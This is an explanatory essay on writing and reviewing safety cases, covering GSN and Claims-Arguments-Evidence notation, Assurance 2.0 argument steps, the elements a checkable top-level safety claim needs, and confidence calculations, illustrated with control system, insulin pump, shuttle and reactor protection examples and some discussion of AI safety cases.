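# Making top-level safety claims precise enough to assess

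## What is a safety case, and why does "acceptably safe" cause trouble?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and some developers of advanced AI have begun to write them too. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The top-level claim is the conclusion the whole case must establish, and very often it is only that the system is "acceptably safe". People can agree to that claim while meaning different things by it. Making it precise means stating it so that someone can check whether it is true, without reducing what it covers.

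A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false; Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is material that engineers collect, such as test results, inspections and failure analyses. The argument explains why this evidence is enough for that claim. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the example of a factory press. A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and an inspection report covers the design. The cage supports a claim that operators' hands will not get trapped in the drive machinery. Together with similar claims about the other hazards, this claim supports the claim that the press is acceptably safe to operate in its plant. Without the claim about operators' hands, readers would have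 to guess why the cage was enough.

The organisation that builds or operates the system normally writes the case. Its own staff review it first, then independent assessors and, in regulated industries, the authority that decides whether the system may go into service. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends that reviewers work in a fixed order: understand the argument, check that its structure is sound, check that it is expressed fully enough to judge, and only then challenge it. How well the last step works depends heavily on who does it. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, John Rushby (2015) worries that a custom-written case may have no readers apart from its developers and the regulator, too few to offset confirmation bias.

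### From accident inquiries to structured arguments

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for reactor designs in the late 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale accident, and legislation made the practice compulsory in 1965. The wider movement started with Lord Robens's committee on health and safety law, which argued in 1972 that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a later one released dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required hazardous sites to produce a "safety report". Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more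 than 75% within a decade, according to Rushby, but other things also changed after the disaster, so this figure doesn't show how much safety cases contributed.

Early safety cases were long narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain considered an American type of reactor that relied more on computers for its safety functions, including shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case found no good way to include the computers, so they required an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. The argument was still often hard to find in the prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning.

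That frustration led to two notations. Adelard, a London consultancy with ties to City University, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a diagram of boxes: "goals" are claims, "solutions" are items of evidence, and "strategies" describe the reasoning between one level and the next. GSN also has boxes for assumptions, justifications and context. Context boxes point to background information or define terms. Rushby regards the difference between the notations as one of emphasis, because CAE users write more about why each step holds, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the diagram. A clear diagram in either notation does not guarantee that the argument is sound.

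### The control system example

The best-known example of GSN, printed in the Club's standard, is for an unnamed control system. Its top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", with two context notes labelled "Operating Role and Context" and "Control System Definition". Two subclaims support the goal. The first is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards. The second is that they developed the software to a safety integrity level (SIL) appropriate to the hazards. SILs grade the rigour of development from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

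The lower levels are more definite:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hazard H1 no longer exists | Formal verification (mathematical proof about a model of the design) |
| Probability of H2 is below one in a million per year | Fault tree analysis (working back from the hazard to the failures that could cause it) |
| Probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year | Fault tree analysis |
| The primary protection system meets SIL 4 | Records of the development process |
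| The secondary protection system meets SIL 2 | Records of the development process |

Further notes refer to separate documents outside the diagram for the "tolerability targets" and the list of hazards, and an assumption box records that the analysts have identified all hazards. In *Safety Case Notations*, the NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway rewrote the same argument as ordinary prose and had to add what the diagram omits: H2 is a catastrophic hazard, H3 is a major one, and the two numbers are the maximums that "our environment" permits for hazards of those classes.

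Suppose two competent reviewers read every document and accept the proof, both fault trees and the development records. They can still disagree about whether the control system is acceptably safe.

Readers of the top goal may have different harms in mind. The goal doesn't specify whether "safe" refers to harm to operators, to people living near the plant, or to the environment, or to harm that an intruder causes by tampering with the controls. In practice, the hazard list determines which harms are covered, but the people who compiled it had already taken some view of which harms counted.

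They may also read the limits differently. One in a thousand per year could apply to each installed unit or to all the units together. If an operator has 1,000 units in service for 30 years and the limits apply to each unit, they allow up to about 30 occurrences of H3 and a 3% chance of H2. If the same limits apply to the whole fleet, they allow a 3% chance of a single H3 and a 0.003% chance of H2. A reviewer could reasonably call only the second situation acceptable, even though the fault trees are the same in both.

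The conditions of use are stated in the context notes and are no clearer. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, showed that readers can take even the plain note "Control System Definition" in three ways. It may be a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, a label identifying which system the argument is about, or a pointer to a document where the reader can look things up. The choice matters as soon as somebody modifies the installed system. If the note is a claim, the case now contains a false premise, and a reviewer should have asked for evidence of the match. A reviewer who took the note as a label had nothing to check, and could go on believing a claim about a system that nobody operates any longer. Graydon found that the official definitions of GSN rule out the first reading but leave the other two plausible,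 and warned that confidence in safety could be misplaced as a result.

Rushby objects instead to the reasoning. The step from "each hazard is under control" to "all hazards are under control" ignores hazards that occur in combination. The software subclaim is also odd, because it describes a method of development and has no stated connection to the subclaim about hazards beside it. Rushby could not tell from the example whether the software is a source of hazards or is there to control them, guessed the latter, and rewrote the case so that the integrity levels feed into the fault trees. The rewritten argument is better, but its top-level claim is still "Control system is acceptably safe to operate", so it remains unclear whose harm, how many units and which system the claim covers.

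### Why the wording survives

The Safety-Critical Systems Club considers it legitimate for an author to leave "safe" undefined in the top-level claim, because the whole structure exists to argue what the word means for the particular system. In the press example, the author defines the press, its operation and the plant in context notes, and deliberately leaves "acceptably safe" to the argument below. The Club lists words that authors must define in verifiable terms wherever they use them, such as "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely", but the list includes neither "safe" nor "acceptable".

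Starting from the broad word makes sense because regulators and the public want to know whether the system is safe. A case that opened with "Interlocks fitted to machinery" (the Club's own example of a badly chosen top goal) would not answer that question. It would also hide the decision that interlocks were the right protection. A broad claim keeps that decision inside the argument, where reviewers can object to it.

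Authors often start a safety case while the design is still changing, before the hazard analysis is finished or anyone has decided where the system will run, so any number they gave would be a guess. "Acceptably safe" can stay the same through every revision of the design, which is convenient for the project but not much help to a reviewer who wants to know what has changed.

However, letting the argument define "safe" makes omissions harder to find. If "safe" means whatever the subclaims add up to, a hazard missing from the subclaims is also missing from the definition, so a reviewer can't use the top-level claim to detect the gap. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* cautions that reviewers already find it harder to identify what an argument leaves out than to examine what it contains. The Ministry's guidance also ranks "System X is acceptably Safe" below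 the same claim with an operating concept attached. The operating concept specifies the conditions of use but leaves the harm and the acceptable limit undefined.

Attwood, Conmy and Kelly (2014) observed that writers on safety cases had concentrated on the structure and content of arguments and said comparatively little about how to phrase them; less than 10% of the GSN standard at the time dealt with language.

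### Assurance 2.0

A more demanding approach comes from Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, an engineer at Adelard and City University who had worked on CAE. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, kept the tree of claims and evidence but tightened the rules for moving from one level to the next. They also put a stricter demand on the claims themselves, which have to be "precise and meaningful statements about system and environment", in the words of Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*. An author may use only five kinds of argument step:

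- Concretion supports a vague or abstract claim with a more precise one, for example by putting limits on named accidents in place of "acceptably safe".
- Substitution supports a claim about one property or model with a claim about another, as when engineers prove something about a model of the shutdown logic and conclude that it holds for the installed equipment.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as one subclaim for each hazard, component or mode of operation.
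- Calculation works out the value in a claim from other claims, as when an analyst computes the yearly probability of H2 from the failure rates of components.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to a test report, an inspection or some other record.

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In an inductive step, the lower claims only lend support. In the control system example, controlling H1, H2 and H3 guarantees control of all hazards only if there are no others and the three do no additional harm in combination. Such a condition, which the other subclaims need in order to entail the claim above, is called a side-claim, and the author has to support it like any other claim. The original diagram includes half of this side-claim as an assumption and omits the other half.

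Whether real cases can meet this standard is open to dispute. Holloway considered safety arguments to be "rarely, if ever, deductive", and in 2015 Rushby called the proposal radical and its feasibility unproven. The two positions are closer than they look, because a deductive step does not make its premises certain. The hazard analysis behind the side-claim may still be wrong. Making the step deductive moves the doubt out of the reasoning, where Rushby sees no rigorous way to weigh it, and into particular claims and pieces of evidence that a reviewer can examine one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow for the early months of a project, when nobody knows the details. An author can complete an inductive step with a placeholder side-claim that something is missing, and leave it visibly unsupported until the evidence arrives.

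The method also requires authors to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim or an argument step if they proved correct. If the fault tree for H2 describes an earlier version of the control system, that is a defeater for the evidence. If one power failure could set off H2 and H3 together, that is a defeater for the decomposition. The author must then show that the doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. When neither is possible, the author records the doubt as residual, assesses its risk, and consciously accepts or rejects it. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when its justification is so good that no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. A case can meet this standard with residual doubts, but only if the author has looked for doubts and has examined and accepted those that remain.

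In this method, a "theory" is a separately justified account of why an assurance technique, such as random testing, supports a certain kind of claim. Authors can reuse a theory across safety cases. A "sentencing statement" can justify the decision to deploy. By then, the author must have refuted every defeater or listed it as a residual risk, and all residual risks must be negligible.

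## What must a safety claim say before anyone can check it?

A safety claim can give an exact failure rate without making clear which system it applies to. In 2020 Robin Bloomfield and N. Chozos wrote *CAE mini-guide 3*, a short guide to top-level claims that drew on experience in established safety-critical industries. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the guide's expectations to examine a claim that Google DeepMind had published about one of its AI models. They looked for the decision that the case supports, the property and the limit for acceptability, the system, its environment, and the period for which the claim stays valid. With confidence, which they treated separately, there are seven elements if the property and its limit are counted as two.

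### Seven elements of a checkable claim

Suppose the maker of an insulin pump claims that the pump is safe in routine use. Here is a vague wording for each element and one that a reviewer could check, with invented figures:

| Element | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| System and boundary | "The insulin pump" | "Pump model P with firmware 2.3, as shipped to wholesalers, including the tubing and the phone app" |
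| Property | "is safe" | "does not cause death, or injury or illness that needs hospital treatment" |
| Acceptance criterion | "to an adequate level" | "more than once per 1,000 patient-years, averaged over all pumps in use" |
| Operating environment | "in routine use" | "when trained adults with type 1 diabetes use it at home, including the mistakes that trained users commonly make" |
| Period or version | "now and in future" | "for four years after first use, or until the maker changes the firmware or the app" |
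| Confidence | "We are confident that" | "Field records support this limit at 95% confidence" |
| Decision served | "For information" | "The regulator will use this claim to decide whether to allow general sale" |

The system's boundary matters because harm can come through a part that one reader includes and another leaves out. If patients set a pump's doses through a phone app, a fault in the app can cause an overdose even when the pump works as designed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain a system model, a simplified description of the parts and how they work together. For an AI product, this description should show whether the claim covers only the language model or also the software that runs it as an agent, its long-term memory, its tools and its guardrails.

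A safety claim must state a property, which is the harm to avoid, and an acceptance criterion, which is how much of that harm people will tolerate. A reviewer needs both because a maker and a regulator may both want to prevent harm that requires hospital treatment, but the regulator may want a limit ten times lower. Deciding who should choose the limit is harder than writing it down. Barrett and colleagues expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes and an automotive one to use a scale of injury severity. They consider external review impossible unless the developer fully defines the property.

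An operating environment includes people as well as places. For an AI system, Barrett and colleagues want the claim to specify the types of user, the tasks, how much the system may do without approval, and what it may access. In the pump example, the maker could dismiss many overdoses as misuse if the claim did not mention common mistakes.

A claim about software needs an expiry date or a version number, preferably both. Barrett and colleagues ask for explicit limits of validity and a list of events that trigger a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment. Whoever writes an AI safety case may not control the version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The writer then has to name the supplier's version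 and explain what happens to the claim when the supplier replaces it.

Confidence is easy to confuse with the acceptance criterion because both can be numbers. Confidence describes how well the evidence supports the claim that the pump meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is a limit of one harmful event per 1,000 patient-years, and that events occur independently at a steady rate. If the true rate were at the limit, the chance of seeing no events in T patient-years would be e^(−T/1000), which falls to 5% when T is about 3,000. The maker therefore needs about 3,000 patient-years without a harmful event to support the claim at 95% confidence, and about 4,600 to support it at 99%.

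Such a percentage covers only the statistics and does not allow for hospitals that failed to report events or early users who were unusually careful. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that one number is not enough to express how much confidence a case provides. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask the developer to assess confidence in the top-level claim, or at least to identify the parts of the case it considers weakest.

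The decision determines how demanding the other elements have to be. At the limit in the example, a one-year trial with 50 patients would lead to an average of 0.05 harmful events, and a year of use by 50,000 patients to 50. A regulator could reasonably accept the claim for the trial and reject it for general sale. A reviewer who doesn't know the decision can check whether the claim is true but not whether it is good enough.

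### Making precise and restricting scope

Authors can revise the claim that a driverless shuttle bus is safe by making it precise or by restricting its scope. "The shuttle causes fewer than one injury per million hours" is precise, because anyone with the injury records can check it. "The shuttle is safe in daylight" restricts the scope to fewer hours of operation but leaves "safe" undefined.

We can tell the two apart by checking whether something that every reader would have counted against the old claim still counts against the new one. A shuttle that hit a pedestrian every night would plainly be unsafe. It would also exceed the limit of one injury per million hours, but it would not contradict the claim about daylight.

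A claim can be precise and still very broad, such as "The shuttle causes fewer than one injury per million hours on any road, in any weather and with any passengers". Reviewers know what would refute this claim, but the operator might never collect enough evidence from snowstorms and mountain roads to support it. One of Adelard's sample claims, "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", is narrower but less precise. It excludes start-up and normal running, but two reviewers can still disagree about what "adequately safe" means.

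Many rewordings make a claim easier to check but also narrow its scope. The maker of the insulin pump could promise at most one case of severe low blood sugar per 1,000 patient-years. That promise is as easy to check as the one about hospital treatment, but it no longer covers infections, electric shocks, allergic reactions or dangerously high blood sugar. Even the shuttle's injury rate narrows the claim for readers who thought that "safe" also covered damage to property.

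Restricting a claim's scope is often the honest choice. A maker with evidence only about adults should make a claim only about adults. The restriction becomes a problem when someone relies on the claim for a broader decision, such as prescribing the pump to children, so whoever makes that decision needs to see that the claim excludes children.

### Why moving the details into context notes may not help

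A claim with all seven elements is long, so authors who use GSN usually keep the claim short and put the details in context notes. But readers may disagree about what a note does. Graydon gives three readings of the note "Control System Definition". Discussion with Tim Kelly, whose 1998 thesis contains one of the first specifications of GSN, suggested a fourth, in which the lower claims inherit the understanding that the note creates, not the information in it.

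Specialists in GSN have also given conflicting instructions. Under the 2011 edition of the standard, which Graydon analysed, authors were not to use context for information that supports a claim. In the same year, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a way of structuring safety arguments that uses context for such information. Under their scheme, an author who attaches a hazard list in effect claims that the document is the hazard list for this system and that it is complete and correct enough for the argument. These approaches are incompatible because a claim about completeness, unlike a definition, can be false.

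Graydon imagines two reviewers who divide a large argument between them. Reviewer A examines the claim with the hazard list attached, takes the attachment as an explanation of the term "hazard list", and sees nothing to verify. Reviewer B examines the supporting claims lower down, takes the attachment as an assertion that the list is complete, and assumes that someone has already verified it. Neither checks the list, so the system could go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed. Graydon does not report a real case, but each reviewer would be following a published account of what context means.

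Graydon's solution is to use context notes only to define terms. Every note takes the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase in the argument and Y is its meaning. Readers assess the argument as if Y replaced X. An author may not give a phrase two meanings in the same part of the argument, or define a phrase in terms of itself. Anything that could be false has to appear elsewhere, usually as a claim with its own evidence.

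Graydon tried this on an argument by Hawkins and colleagues that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". In the new version, "insulin pump" means the device described in a particular design document, as shipped to wholesalers. "Adequately safe" is defined by a named standard or guidance document, and "routine use" means following the user's guide to treat the conditions in named treatment guidelines. The original argument relied on a context note for the completeness of its hazard list. Graydon replaced this note with a separate claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards.

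Reviewers of the new version can see which statements need evidence and which only explain a term. The top-level claim would still be vague, though, if the named standard defines "adequately safe" loosely. The definition of "routine use" also narrows the claim by excluding harm to patients who don't follow the user's guide. None of the three definitions specifies a period of validity, a level of confidence or the decision the claim supports.

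Later standards have not settled on one meaning of context. Text for version 2.4 of the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a common data format for assurance cases, cites Graydon and defines context as "PHRASE is interpreted as EXPLICATION". But it also lets authors leave the explication empty and refer to a document instead, which brings back the pointer that Graydon wanted to eliminate. A summary of the international assurance case standard, Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, describes context as the scope and assumptions that bound claims. An assumption can be false, so readers who follow that description may try to verify a context note that readers who follow Graydon would treat only as a definition. A reviewer can expose the difference by writing each note into the claim and asking the author whether the resulting sentence is what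 they meant.

### Types of claim about AI systems

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI, and classified the claims, arguments and evidence. Their types of claim differ in how much they give a reviewer to test. The wordings below are shortened from their examples, except for the last, which follows their description of threshold-based arguments:

| Type | Typical wording | What a reviewer can test | What it leaves out |
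|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | X is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | Whether people use X only for that task and in those workplaces | Which harms count, and how much harm is acceptable |
| Marginal | X is at least as safe as the previous version on misuse benchmarks | How both versions score on the same benchmarks | Whether the previous version was safe, and any harm the benchmarks don't measure |
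| Constrained | X is safe with text from internal sources when authorised employees use it | Whether X rejects other inputs and other users | What "safe" means within those limits, and what happens beyond them |
| Capability-limited | X cannot connect to the internet | Whether any route to a connection exists | The harm X can do with the abilities it still has |
| Threshold-based | The estimated risk from X is below a stated limit | The estimate and its comparison with the limit | Why the limit is acceptable, and risks missing from the estimate |

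Lee and colleagues deliberately let the types overlap. Their example of an absolute claim includes a task and a setting, so it is restricted as well as vague. They describe absolute claims as placeholders for more specific subclaims. Similarly, the Safety-Critical Systems Club lets authors leave "safe" undefined in the claim and define it in the argument.

Marginal claims, which hold that one system is at least as safe as another, are useful when nobody can measure safety directly but both systems can take the same tests. In the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, such claims often did not establish whether anyone had assured the baseline system's safety, or did not set a numerical limit. Small losses in safety can also accumulate from one release to the next. Suppose the benchmarks cannot detect a rise of less than 5% in the rate of harmful outputs. Ten releases could each pass as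 "at least as safe" as the one before while that rate rose by more than 60%. Comparing every release with the same well-studied version would prevent most of this drift.

In one kind of constrained claim, the author claims that the system is safe within a validated range of operation and that it halts, reduces its functions or hands over to a person when it detects that it has left that range. This gives reviewers more to test, because they can push the system outside the range and see how it responds. They also need to know how often it fails to detect that it has left the range.

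Lee and colleagues divide capability-limited claims by the source of the limit. In a control-based claim, engineers impose the limit, for example by disconnecting the network or allowing only approved tools. In an intrinsic claim, the limit belongs to the model itself, which may lack some knowledge or be trained to refuse certain requests. If a separate filter blocks the requests, the claim is control-based. Engineers can inspect a network connection or a list of approved tools, but claims about what a model is unable to do depend much more on adversarial tests. If testers fail to elicit a capability, that shows only that they did not find a way with the methods they tried. For both kinds of claim, the author must still argue that the missing capability is necessary for the harm in question.

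The threshold-based type is less developed than the others. Lee and colleagues list it but give an example only in their discussion of arguments, where the conclusion of a risk assessment is that System X "does not pose unacceptable risk". That wording contains no threshold, so it is no easier to check than "acceptably safe". They also warn that the thresholds regulators and developers increasingly use, such as limits on computing power, model capability or safety scores, are often incomplete or context-dependent.

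Authors can combine the types to fill some of the gaps. For instance, a company might claim that version 3 of its assistant has no internet access, is available only to authorised employees, and discloses confidential records fewer than once per million requests. A reviewer could test the access restrictions and estimate the disclosure rate. The only harm this claim covers is disclosure, and the company would still have to state how long the claim holds, how much confidence the evidence supports and which decision depends on it.

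## How does a vague claim become a precise one?

In Assurance 2.0, an author makes "acceptably safe" precise by keeping the vague claim at the top of the safety case and placing a precise claim beneath it. A side-claim gives the conditions under which the precise claim is enough. This step is called concretion, and it is one of the standard argument steps that *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives from the structure of real cases.

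In Rushby's examples, the claim that a system is "safe" can rest on limits on the probability of particular losses or failures, and the claim that it is "secure" can rest on a claim that it is secure against specific threats. Bloomfield and Rushby add a software example, in which the claim that a system is correct rests on the claim that it satisfies its high-level requirements. In each example, the precise claim could be true and the vague one false. The list of threats may be incomplete, or the requirements may be mistaken. The side-claim has to exclude these possibilities, for instance by asserting that no other threats matter.

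Call the vague claim C, the precise claim S and the side-claim W (for "warrant", an older name for whatever justifies an inference). The step is deductive if W and S together entail C:

W → (S → C), which is equivalent to (W and S) → C

The second form shows that W is logically just another premise. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) keep it separate because S describes the system, while W concerns whether S is good enough. They say an author can support W with its own argument, move it to a separate subcase, or leave it as an explicit assumption.

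Without W, many concretions would only restrict the scope of the claim. An author who can't support W should narrow the top-level claim openly.

### The precise claim must be enough

The precise claim, S, has to be sufficient for the vague claim, C. A precise claim that merely follows from C is easy to write but much less useful. For example, if a reactor's protection system is acceptably safe, its sensors have power and it works more often than not. Anyone can check those two claims, but a system that failed on four demands out of ten could satisfy both.

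Claims that follow from C are useful to critics, who can refute C by showing that one of them is false, for example by showing that the sensors have no power. Confirming these claims does little to support C. A project can confirm that its staff are trained, its documents are current and its code has passed review, and still have no argument that the system is safe.

A reviewer can test a concretion by trying to describe a system for which W and S are both true but which nobody would call acceptably safe. If such a system exists, the step fails. For example, the driverless shuttle that hit a pedestrian every night satisfies a claim about safety in daylight, so that claim is not enough to show that a system is safe.

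C need not entail S. S often demands more than C does, so a system can fail to meet S and still be acceptably safe. If S limits a protection system to one failure in 1,000 demands and it fails twice, this particular argument for its safety no longer holds. The system might still be acceptable at a plant with a good second means of shutting down.

### A constructed example: reactor protection

Here is an invented example. A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and "trips" the reactor (shuts it down quickly) when they reach dangerous values. The author starts with this claim:

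C: The reactor protection system is acceptably safe.

Beneath it, the author puts a precise claim:

S: The system fails to trip with probability below 0.001 per demand, for the listed trip conditions at plant X.

A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to trip, and the number in S is a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The number is realistic, since early nuclear protection systems typically had to support a limit of about one in 1,000 through extensive random testing, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

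With S, reviewers know which event counts as a failure, how often it may happen and in which conditions. But the limit could still apply either to each trip condition or to the average over all of them. If one rare condition accounts for one demand in 2,000, the system could miss that condition every time and add only 0.0005 to the average. The author should therefore apply the limit to each listed condition separately.

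S still does not entail C. For that, the author needs W, which is the claim that all of the following are true:

1. Failure to trip is the only way in which this system could contribute to serious harm, or the other ways are negligible.
2. The list includes every condition at plant X in which the reactor must trip to prevent serious harm.
3. A trip, when it happens, is fast and complete enough to prevent that harm.
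4. Demands occur no more than once a year on average.
5. One failed trip per 1,000 years is an acceptable rate, given the harm that a failed trip at plant X could do.
6. The plant and the protection system will stay as the analysts described them for as long as the claim applies.

Most of the safety judgement is in W. At one demand a year, S permits up to one failed trip per 1,000 years, so the chance of at least one failed trip over a plant life of 40 years is up to about 4%. At ten demands a year, that rises to about 33%, although the protection system and the evidence for S are the same. The judgement also depends on the consequences of a failed trip. People might accept a 4% chance of damage to one replaceable component, but very few would accept the same chance of having to evacuate a city.

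Other equipment can also affect whether C is true. If plant X has a second shutdown system that also fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the first, both fail together about once in a million demands. At one demand a year, the chance of an unprotected demand over 40 years falls to about 0.004%. If a single fault can disable both systems, the improvement may be far smaller. So two plants could install the same protection system and have equally good evidence for S, yet C could be true at one and false at the other.

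The author can move some of this content from W to S. If S were "fewer than one failed trip per 1,000 years", it would include the rate of demands, so S would need more evidence and W less. But measurement can't settle part 5. Plant records can show how often something happens, and physics can show how much harm it would do, but neither can show that the harm is acceptable, so a conclusion that contains the word "acceptably" needs a premise about what is acceptable.

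### What kind of statement is the side-claim?

W combines several kinds of statement, and each needs a different kind of support:

| Kind of statement | Reactor example | Possible support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Serious harm" means a release of radioactivity beyond the site boundary | Evidence that the regulator and other readers use the words this way | Harms that the definition excludes |
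| Regulator's ruling | The regulator permits one failed trip per 1,000 years at plants of this type | The published ruling, and a check that plant X meets its conditions | Whether the limit is a good one |
| Engineering finding | The list of trip conditions is complete, and demands occur at most once a year | Hazard analysis, simulations and plant records | Conditions that nobody considered, and later changes |
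| Value judgement | The benefits of running the plant justify the remaining risk | Reasons, including who would suffer the harm, who benefits and what a safer design would cost | Disagreement between people who accept the same facts |

Defining a vague term as the precise claim can mislead people who rely on the case. Suppose the author writes that "acceptably safe" means, for the purposes of this case, that S is true. W is then true by definition, so the step is deductive and nobody needs a hazard analysis to support it. However, C now means no more than S, while a resident who reads "acceptably safe" on the cover will believe that someone has considered how often demands occur and what a failed trip would do. Because a definition of this kind can't be false, reviewers should check it against what the people relying on the case understand by the words.

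A regulator's ruling is easy to document and may be enough for a licensing decision. But it shows only that the regulator accepts a limit under certain conditions. A limit set for plants with two shutdown systems, for example, does not automatically apply to a plant with one.

Rushby considers concretion particularly relevant where regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Meeting a fixed limit is not enough by itself under that principle. A system that only just meets the limit of 0.001 is not acceptable if a cheap modification would cut failures tenfold. W would therefore need a seventh part stating that no reasonably practicable improvement remains.

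Engineering findings can have strong evidence. For example, plant records showing twelve demands in 20 years would support part 4 well. The completeness of the list is harder to establish because it is a claim that something does not exist. For similar claims about hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method, though analysts who do this can still miss something.

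Evidence can inform a value judgement without settling it. The author can at least record who made the judgement, when, and what information they had about the consequences.

A single sentence such as "The stated limit is an appropriate interpretation of acceptable safety" is a poor way to write W, because W mixes these kinds and a reviewer would not know whether to ask for a ruling, a plant record or an argument about fairness. If the author lists the parts separately, a reactor physicist can examine part 3 and the regulator can examine part 5.

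Assurance 2.0 does not force an author to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a branch of an argument as complete if it ends in a claim marked as an assumption. An author could therefore mark all of W as an assumption, provide thousands of test results for S, and have a complete argument that leaves most of the safety judgement unsupported. Reviewers would have to notice this and object that the assumption is not reasonable as it stands.

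### Doubt about the side-claim limits confidence in safety

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed two formulas for how much confidence a concretion passes up to C. In both, confidence is a subjective probability, an assessor's degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1. The argument supports C only if W and S are both true, so both formulas estimate the probability that they are.

The first formula is a product:

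P(W) × P(S)

It is exact if W and S are independent. If they are not, P(S) should be the probability of S given that W is true. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assessors already estimate it this way, because they judge each claim assuming the rest of the case is true.

The second formula adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. In the worst case, W and S are never false together, and the total doubt is the sum of the two separate doubts. That leaves:

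P(W) + P(S) − 1

This formula is more cautious and needs no assumption about independence. With confidence of 0.80 in W and 0.95 in S, the product is 0.76 and the sum of doubts gives 0.75. Other values show which improvements are worth making:

| Confidence in W | Confidence in S | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
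| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.850 |

Even perfect evidence for S can't raise the result above 0.80, the confidence in W. Halving the doubt about W raises the result more than removing all doubt about S. If the operator of plant X has money for either another year of testing or a second hazard analysis, the hazard analysis is the better choice on these numbers.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either formula for general use. Both give lower and lower values towards the top of a large argument, whatever its structure. In one of their earlier calculations, the product formula turned 99% confidence in every claim at the bottom of a four-level argument into only 7% confidence at the top.

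The change makes little difference to concretion. For steps with a single subclaim, the new method still multiplies confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the side-claim, but also multiplies by a factor for the strength of the inference. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, confidence of 0.8 in the subclaim, 0.9 in the side-claim and an inference factor of 0.95 give 0.684. The reactor figure stays at 0.76 if the factor is 1 and falls if the factor is lower. Bloomfield and Rushby also remark that the conditions in side-claims are often the main source of residual doubt.

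These figures measure how much confidence the argument provides, which can differ from the probability that the reactor is safe. If W and S entail C, then C is at least as probable as W and S together, and may be more probable. For example, if the list omits a trip condition that never arises, W is false but the reactor is no more dangerous.

It is also unclear what 0.80 confidence in a value judgement would mean. An assessor could estimate the chance that the regulator will agree with part 5, but that is a prediction about the regulator. It would be clearer to let whoever has the authority decide part 5, and to use probabilities only for the five factual parts. Those five would still need strong support, because if they are independent, 0.95 confidence in each gives only 0.77 confidence in all five.

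### Can any precise claim entail "safe"?

A serious objection to the whole procedure rests on the philosopher Carl Hempel's argument that scientific laws depend on conditions that nobody can list in full. Rushby illustrates this with the law that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. The law fails if an unyielding material encases part of the bar, or if someone is hammering one end flat, and a critic can always think of another exception.

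The same seems to be true of the reactor. Maintenance staff might leave the protection system in test mode, or an intruder might change the temperature at which it trips. The author can add a condition to W to rule out each of these, but a critic can then suggest another problem, such as a flood. If W contains only a finite list of specific conditions, W and S could both be true of an unsafe reactor, so they don't entail C. If the author adds "and nothing else that matters will go wrong", the entailment holds, but W is now as vague as "acceptably safe". According to this objection, every step from a precise claim to "safe" is inductive, and authors should admit it.

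Philosophers disagree about Hempel's argument, and Rushby cites some who reject it outright. His own reply is the practical one that an inductive step must be missing some premise that would make it deductive, and if nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is a fallacy. Anyone who knew something about the missing premise would have a duty to include it, so whoever writes an inductive step must know nothing about the gap and can't estimate its size. Calling the step inductive is honest, but it gives reviewers nothing to investigate.

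A deductive step commits the author to a definite set of conditions. In Rushby's words, "this is where we make our stand". He concedes that, as philosophy, this is hubris, but he expects it to provoke more effective review. He supports this prediction with reasoning rather than an experiment.

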